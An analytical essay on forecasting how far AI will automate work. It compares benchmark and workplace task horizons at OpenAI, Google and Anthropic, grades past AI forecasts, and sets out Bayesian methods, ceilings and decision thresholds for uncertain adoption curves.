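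*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines whether the weak links, the tasks that still need people, ever run out. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and let technology automate ever more complex ones. If there is no limit to complexity and enough tasks are very complex, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If the complexity of human tasks has an upper bound, technology eventually reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do, and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in the capital that workers use.

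Task length can stand in for complexity here. If no task took a person longer than a working year of 2,000 hours, a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months would cover all of them in 28 months, ignoring failures. Suppose instead that the share of tasks longer than the horizon falls by only 7% each time the horizon doubles. At the same growth rate, the horizon would pass about a fifth of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks automated would then grow fastest at the start, with no S-shape, and never quite reach 100%. Data on short tasks can't distinguish these two cases, because they differ only in the longest tasks.

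### Law and demand

Some tasks stay with people because the law requires it. An engineer has to seal a building's plans and a lawyer has to answer for a court filing, even if AI drafted both. These rules limit how far AI can replace people more than how much people can use it. The engineer may need only a minute to approve what once took a week, so AI can take over most of the hours without eliminating the job. Legislators can also loosen or tighten the rules, and data on past automation can't predict those changes.

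Employment depends on demand as well. Suppose AI does half the work in making a product, at no cost, and competition halves the price. If customers then buy twice as much, employment in that trade doesn't change. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, it falls by 30%, and if they buy four times as much, it doubles. The automation share is 50% in all three cases. People may also prefer a human for some services even when AI does them equally well, as audiences do with live music, but nobody has good figures for how much work that preference would protect.

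### How much work does AI do now?

Tests of AI on professional work have produced very different results. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experts from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, write tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared AI's results with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model won or tied 47.6% of the time, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, released within weeks of GDPval, was 2.5%.

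The difference shows how much a measured ceiling would depend on the choice of tasks. GDPval's tasks take about seven hours on average, about a quarter as long as the freelance projects. Many freelance projects also require a complete set of working files, such as an animation or a game, and one broken file can make the whole project unacceptable, much as in Gans and Goldfarb's model, where qualities multiply. A curve fitted to GDPval would be close to saturating, while the Remote Labor Index has most of its range left.

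Surveys of firms come closer to measuring work actually done. Between November 2025 and early 2026, the US Census Bureau included detailed questions about AI in its business survey, and about 117,000 businesses answered. About 18% of firms were using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 65% limited it to three or fewer kinds of worker task. Only 2% of firms reported a fall in employment because of AI.

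Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number, according to a summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. At most about one in ten AI-using firms, or 2% of all firms, had therefore replaced more than a small number. The survey doesn't show how many hours were involved.

The few reported reductions in employment were more likely at firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in their operations. Once the Census researchers accounted for these differences, the number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to job cuts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a rise in the number of employees using chatbots would be a poor early sign of falling employment, and that a rise in the number of functions in which each firm uses AI would be a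 better one.

AI companies' own usage data cover much heavier users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the figure for October was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. By these figures, agents accounted for 76% of all workdays in August and 85% in October, but those aren't their shares of the work done, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful.

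In OpenAI's data, use of agents had grown in every kind of research activity since January, but high-level planning remained a very small part of their output. Attendance fell at the office hours where teams helped colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is a small but direct sign of AI replacing human work. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, as in the weak-link models. It also names computing power as a limit.

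The bottleneck may move. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. When asked about certain ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Such heavy use is also expensive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the median researcher's use in October as $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. That is roughly ten times what a typical full-time employee in the United States earns in a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and prices have been falling quickly, so cost seems more likely to delay such use than to limit it permanently. For now, few other employers could afford to copy OpenAI's researchers.

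Anthropic has an index that comes closer to measuring the share of work that is automated. It weights tasks by the human time they take. The Rundown AI reports that, by this index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

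In the task-length model with a spread of three doublings, a rise from 1% to 26% would require the horizon to double about every five weeks. No measured horizon has grown that fast. Either the company's tasks differ less in length than the model assumes, or people began handing over tasks that AI could already do. In the second case, some of the growth comes from a backlog that will run out, and growth in the share would slow even if Claude kept improving at the same pace.

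Most published usage data also measure automation as a share of AI use rather than of all work. Anthropic's Economic Index classified 77% of business use through the company's API as automation in September 2025, compared with about half of use in its chat app. Both shares could rise to 100% while AI did only a small part of all work.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 Naam, a technology writer, argued that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He measured the length of task that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google, and compared it with benchmark estimates, which he made by converting scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR-style horizons. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September,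 the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer than the larger pair, which compares the work of one company's agents with the benchmark results of a stronger model and so makes the gap about four times as wide. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since METR considers even its 50% horizons unreliable above 16 hours.

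For OpenAI, Naam used the November follow-up to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes reports the follow-up's estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention. Placing each task-length band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and drawing a METR-style success curve through the two rates gives rough horizons for March and October.

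| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so OpenAI's data support his estimate of the horizon's length. His other claim, that the workplace horizon is growing far more slowly than forecast, holds only at 80% success. At 50%, the implied horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved because success rates rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. This pattern is consistent with the rising tide that Mertens and colleagues describe.

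The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because both observed rates are well below 80%. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam compared June with October, so his growth rates may differ from these.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports Naam's general picture. It reports no significant speed-up, as mentioned earlier, and describes AI automating some components of research while people remain involved. Neither finding depends on a particular horizon. The 88% of code changes that still needed a person would be consistent with a short workplace horizon, but people might step in even when the AI hasn't failed, for example because a rule requires someone to review each change.

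Naam himself lists three objections: Epoch's index may be the wrong measure to convert, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the workplace tasks may be impossible. Anthropic has published too little for outsiders to test the second. The third matters a great deal at 80% success, because if a fifth of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible, for example because the idea doesn't work or a file is missing, even a perfect AI could not exceed 80%. The table shows the October horizons for different shares of impossible tasks, counting success only on the possible ones.

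| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

Impossible tasks could explain a factor of two or three, far less than 33. A difference in how the two sides measure human time could explain more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's original paper, bases its human times on people who had relevant expertise but were new to the code or problem. On a handful of METR's own software issues, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to researchers who know the project, a task it rates at two hours could be rated at ten hours or more on METR's scale.

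The 80% benchmark horizons are also disputed. If Moss is right that METR's are about ten times too long, most of the gap would disappear. The statistician who disagreed with him got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's, which would widen the gap.

Workplace success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. In the EconoTimes figures, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Delegating more of the first kind would raise the average even if the agents didn't improve. Researchers who trust agents more may instead give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so neither the rise in success nor the slow growth at 80% measures capability alone.

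Counting only tasks finished without intervention also sets a high standard. Using an earlier method, OpenAI found in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. That help may have been a single sentence or an hour of debugging, which affects how much work the agents saved.

None of the objections refutes Naam's main point that benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. METR's own November tests of judgement support this, and Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

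The gap's effect on automation depends on whether it stays constant. If workplace horizons are 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons but also double every four months, they are 20 months behind. If they grow more slowly, the delay increases over time. At the rates implied by OpenAI's March and October figures, agents would complete half of eight-hour tasks alone by mid-2027, but 80% of them only by about 2034. Employers who can easily check results could therefore automate much of this work years before those who cannot.

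## How should one forecast when the ceiling is unknown?

For a year or two ahead, extending the recent trend has usually predicted AI progress better than expecting a slowdown. Over longer periods the forecast depends on the ceiling, so giving probabilities to several curves is safer than choosing one. A decision can still be easy when the ceiling is unknown, because preparing unnecessarily may do far less harm than being unprepared if growth continues.

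### Forecasts scored in 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

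| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
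| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

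Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now. The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI is therefore much more about capability and revenue than about the automation share.

Todd's results also depend on the choice of questions. He evaluated his own forecasts, made mainly for LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Several of the questions asked about tests that AI was still far from passing. One advance in reasoning can raise the scores on all of these tests, so five low forecasts are not independent mistakes.

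AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead scores the most prominent public predictions and suggests the opposite. By September 2026, one of its five settled predictions had come true. The other four, including one that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, had overestimated how quickly AI would progress. Prominent predictions tend to be extreme, so this sample is also biased.

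The usual direction of error has also changed over time. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress too quickly. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports that her forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue.

### Which trend to extend

In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and the long-run trend, which implied just under 20 hours, then added a little in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she judged the forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's tasks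 can't measure horizons that long, so it may never be possible to score her new guess.

Her forecast was too low because she gave the old trend too much weight. Starting from Opus 4.5's level, thirteen months of growth gives a horizon of about 17 hours if it doubles every seven months and 46 hours if it doubles every four. Todd says his own forecasts were low for the same reason. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends.

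He also misjudged percentage scores. On the log-odds scale, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who starts at 10% and expects another two-point gain will predict 12% rather than 20%.

Forecasts of a further speed-up can also be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Time horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical rate of every 210 days, but there was no large jump.

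### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. The model gave a 45% weight to time horizons growing faster than exponentially. In June, titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the model had neither a strong theoretical basis nor enough support from data, and that many different curves fit the same past horizons.

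*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the point about many curves and some of the errors. Corrections moved one median date from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. It still defends faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and the horizon can reach infinity with finite effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) only if it grows faster than exponentially. The argument is valid if such an AI arrives, but it does not show when growth must start to speed up.

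Recent data can hardly settle this dispute. Suppose one curve doubles every four months, while another first doubles in four months and then takes 10% less time for each successive doubling. After a year they differ by about 30%, less than the uncertainty in METR's recent measurements. After three years they differ by a factor of about 7,000, and four months later the faster curve becomes infinite.

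AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates substantially in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's original model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) switched to how much AI speeds up programmers as the preferred basis for the forecast, partly because nobody knows what time horizon full automation of coding would require.

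The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From it they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and they then extended several trends.

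| Method | Date of AI that can replace the best researchers |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Trend in AI's effect on software research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | late 2027 |
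| Exponential trend in staff's reports of AI's effect on their productivity | mid-2028 |

The methods' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because several depend on data from Anthropic and none of the extrapolated trends has a ceiling. The forecasters' earlier model also gave a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive in the group. Keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 estimate treats it as exact, but METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the true speed-up is smaller, the forecast dates should be later.

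Still, the group's record gives some reason to take it seriously. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Although the scenario was too fast, Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts.

### Short horizons and long ones

The record of past forecasts supports extending the recent trend, but only for a year or two. Most of the scored forecasts covered less than two years, and the capabilities involved did not reach a ceiling in that time, so these forecasts provide no evidence of how well anyone can predict one.

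Assuming a doubling time of four months instead of seven multiplies a 13-month forecast by 2.6 and a five-year forecast by 86. Earlier long-range extrapolations, such as those for nuclear power and the computing power used to train AI, failed badly once growth slowed.

Longer forecasts based on judgement have not clearly done better. *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, published by Gizmodo, reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and AI reached that standard in 2025. In the newer LEAP survey, experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. Reaching that share from the level at the end of 2025 would take growth of roughly 26% to 33% a year. The share grew by 28% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, so the experts' forecast is close to an extrapolation.

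Superforecasters were less cautious about their own field. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on this test by July 2026.

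### A prior for the ceiling

When a technology's ceiling is hard to estimate from its own data, a forecaster can start with the ceilings of comparable technologies. To avoid survivorship bias, the comparison should include every technology that once reached the same level of adoption. For AI in US firms, that means every technology that reached 25% of firms.

Suppose a forecaster finds 20 comparable cases, and five of them stopped below 40%. The forecaster would then start with a 25% probability that AI automation has a ceiling below 40%. If the AI data are twice as likely under a ceiling that low as under a higher one, that probability rises from 25% to 40%.

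To test the method, the forecaster can hide what happened to each old technology after it reached 25%, then predict its final level from the other 19. If the method gives 80% ranges, about 80% of the final levels should fall inside them.

When there are no comparable technologies, a forecaster can use as a scale prior the assumption from Sandberg and colleagues, described earlier, that the ceiling exceeds z with probability y/z. In 2015 this prior would have given solar power a 10% chance of growing as much as it had by 2025, and wind power a 34% chance. Both probabilities are low, but the logistic fits of the time put the ceilings well below the levels both technologies later reached.

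The scale prior is not neutral. If 25% of firms use AI and the ceiling cannot exceed 100%, this prior gives a median ceiling of 40% and only an 8% chance of a ceiling above 80%. A prior that treats every ceiling from 25% to 100% as equally likely gives a median of 62.5% and a 27% chance. A forecaster should try both priors. If the forecast changes this much between them, the data do not yet determine it.

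### Borrowing from other countries and sectors

A hierarchical model estimates many ceilings together. It assumes that the ceilings of different countries or sectors vary around a common average, and pulls each separate estimate towards that average, most strongly where the data are weakest. If the ceilings have a standard deviation of τ and a sector's own estimate has a standard error of s, the weight on the sector's own estimate is

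τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose ceilings in other sectors average 60% of firms, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, while an early fit for construction gives 20% with a standard error of 40 points. The construction fit gets 12% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 55%. If more data reduce the standard error to 10 points and the fit still gives 20%, its weight rises to 69% and the combined estimate falls to 32%.

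The model helps only if the sectors are similar enough. If construction firms have much less use for AI than software firms, borrowing data from software will make the early estimate for construction worse. A forecaster can use information about each sector, such as how much of its work people do on computers, to replace the common average with a more suitable one. To check the result, the forecaster can hide the later data for sectors that adopted early and see whether the combined model or separate fits predict it better. If the separate fits do better, the sectors have too little in common.

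### Averaging over curves

A forecaster who doesn't know the shape of the curve can give each candidate curve a weight. After each new reading, the forecaster can multiply each weight by how probable the reading was under that curve, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%.

Suppose AI does 2% of the hours worked in an economy, and its share is growing at a rate that would double it in a year. Three curves match this level and growth rate: an exponential, a logistic with a ceiling of 40% and a logistic with a ceiling of 8%. If past data fit all three equally well, the forecaster starts by giving each a weight of one-third.

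| Years ahead | Exponential | Logistic, 40% ceiling | Logistic, 8% ceiling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 7.4% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 12.8% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 26.8% | 7.8% | 32.8% |

The highest forecast is 10% above the lowest after one year and eight times the lowest after five. The average summarizes the forecasts well at first, but by the fifth year it is close to only one of them, so the forecaster should report each outcome and its probability.

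New data change the weights slowly. Suppose the true ceiling is 8% and the forecaster gets a reading every quarter with a standard error of 10%. Even if the first reading falls exactly on the 8% curve, that curve's weight rises only from 33.3% to 33.4%. A first reading 18% below the exponential, almost two standard errors, would raise the weight to only about 35%.

If every reading falls exactly on the 8% curve, its weight reaches 44% after a year, 65% after 15 months and 91% after 18 months. By then the share has passed half its ceiling. Real forecasters would learn more slowly, because they also have to keep re-estimating the curves.

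Averaging has a good record in other fields. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the best entries in the M4 Competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, combined several methods, and that combining works best when the methods' errors are not strongly correlated. Averaging three forecasts with equally large, uncorrelated errors reduces the typical error by 42%, but by only 3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Three curves fitted to the same short series will often make similar errors, so adding a forecast based on different data, such as firms' stated plans, helps more than adding another curve.

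One can test the average by making forecasts from earlier dates and comparing its accuracy with that of each curve. The weights should depend only on data from before each forecast, since later data would make the average look more accurate than it was.

### Bounds from outside the series

Counting everyone who could use a technology gives an upper bound on adoption that doesn't depend on the growth curve. The forecaster starts with all firms or workers and removes those that could not use it or would gain nothing from it. If 30% of firms have no task that AI could help with, adoption cannot exceed 70%. A good check is to look for a comparable group that has already passed the bound, which would mean the count excluded too many firms or workers.

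For work done by AI agents, the number of chips and the electricity to run them set a similar limit. The forecaster estimates it by dividing the available computing power by the amount needed for an hour's worth of work. This limit rises as chips and software improve, so the forecaster also forecasts chip and software improvements separately.

A bound is useful only if growth could reach it within the forecast period. In the example of three curves, a bound of 50% of hours would not affect any forecast for the first four years, when even the exponential reaches only 32%, but it would cut off the exponential in the fifth year. A bound 100 times the present level would not limit the next six doublings.

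Sandberg and colleagues add that the one-third rule described earlier might be trustworthy only with a ceiling from independent evidence of this kind.

### When should an alarm change a decision?

titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty and advises against decisions based on weak models. The AI Futures Project's response agrees about such plans but argues that nobody can avoid making a forecast. Someone deciding whether to attend law school, for example, has to pay now for a benefit spread over a whole career. Ignoring AI in that decision amounts to assuming that it will not change legal work soon.

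The calculation needs only a rough probability and two costs. Let C be the money wasted by preparing for growth that then stops, D the extra loss from being unprepared for growth that continues, and q the probability that growth will soon stop. Preparing is worthwhile as long as

q < D/(C + D)

If an unneeded retraining programme would waste $10 million and not having one when it is needed would cost $90 million, the government should keep preparing until it is more than 90% sure that growth will stop.

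The same costs determine how reliable an alarm has to be. If a test detects a real ceiling with probability s and gives a false alarm with probability α, an alarm multiplies the odds of a ceiling by s/α. The alarm justifies stopping only if

α < s × q/(1 − q) × C/D

The table assumes that a low ceiling has a probability of one-third before the alarm, like the 8% curve above, and that the test detects 90% of real ceilings.

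| Cost of being unprepared, relative to needless preparation | Certainty needed to stop preparing | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 45% |
| 3 times | 75% | 15% |
| 9 times | 90% | 5% |
| 45 times | 98% | 1% |

A stricter alarm takes longer to detect a real slowdown, so D and C must also include the losses from waiting. Given the costs of the retraining programme, the forecaster in the worked example should keep preparing for 18 months, because no earlier reading would raise the weight of the 8% curve above 90%. A government that starts with cheap, reversible steps will waste less if the ceiling turns out to be real.

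Other organisations may rightly make the opposite choice from the same forecast. A power company might lose $90 million if it builds a plant that stands idle, but only $10 million if it builds too late. It should build only if the chance of a ceiling is below 10%. If the chance is one-third, it should wait for evidence that growth will continue, even though no alarm has sounded.

### Early signs of saturation

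A slowdown in the total is a late sign of saturation because new growth in one place can hide slowing growth in another. It is more useful to track the parts of the total, the people who have not yet adopted the technology, or inputs that take time to produce results.

| Observation | Why it can come before a bend in the total |
|---|---|
| More firms or workers stop using AI | New users hide the departures until fewer arrive |
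| Adoption levels off in the leading sectors, well below 100% | Sectors that started later keep the total rising |
| Fewer non-users plan to start, and more say they have no use for AI | Future adopters must come from this group |
| Existing users stop giving AI more of their work | New users keep the total hours rising |
| Employers have already handed over most tasks that AI does reliably | Growth that comes from a backlog ends when the backlog does |
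| Orders for chips or requests for power connections fall | Capacity from earlier orders is still arriving |
| The same increase in training computation brings smaller gains on new, harder tasks | Developers can keep progress steady for a while by spending more |

Departures are especially informative because they can reveal a ceiling that the early total hides. Suppose each user recruits new ones at a rate k, which falls in proportion to the share of firms still available, and a fraction d of users leave each year but may return. The share y then follows

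y' = ky(1 − y) − dy

If k is the adoption rate and d is the rate at which users leave, early growth is g = k − d, and the ceiling is g/(g + d). If adoption grows 40% a year and 10% of users leave each year, the ceiling is 80%. If 40% leave, the ceiling is 50%, even though early growth is the same. A survey that asks the same firms repeatedly could measure this difference in d years before it appears in total adoption. The calculation assumes that k and d stay constant, but better AI would probably change both.

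Each sign can also mislead. Users may leave one AI product for another, chip orders may fall just before a new generation, and large firms' AI use dipped in 2025 before growth resumed. The latest evidence suggests that capability is not saturating. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, although this finding rests on the same partly redacted evidence.

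Several signs from different sources can together justify a decision that none would justify alone. Given the retraining programme's costs and a one-third chance of a low ceiling, the evidence must multiply the odds of a low ceiling by more than 18. If one sign is four times as likely under a low ceiling as under continued growth, and a second, independent sign is five times as likely, together they multiply the odds by 20. Answers to two questions in the same survey would be weaker evidence, because an unusual sample could affect both.
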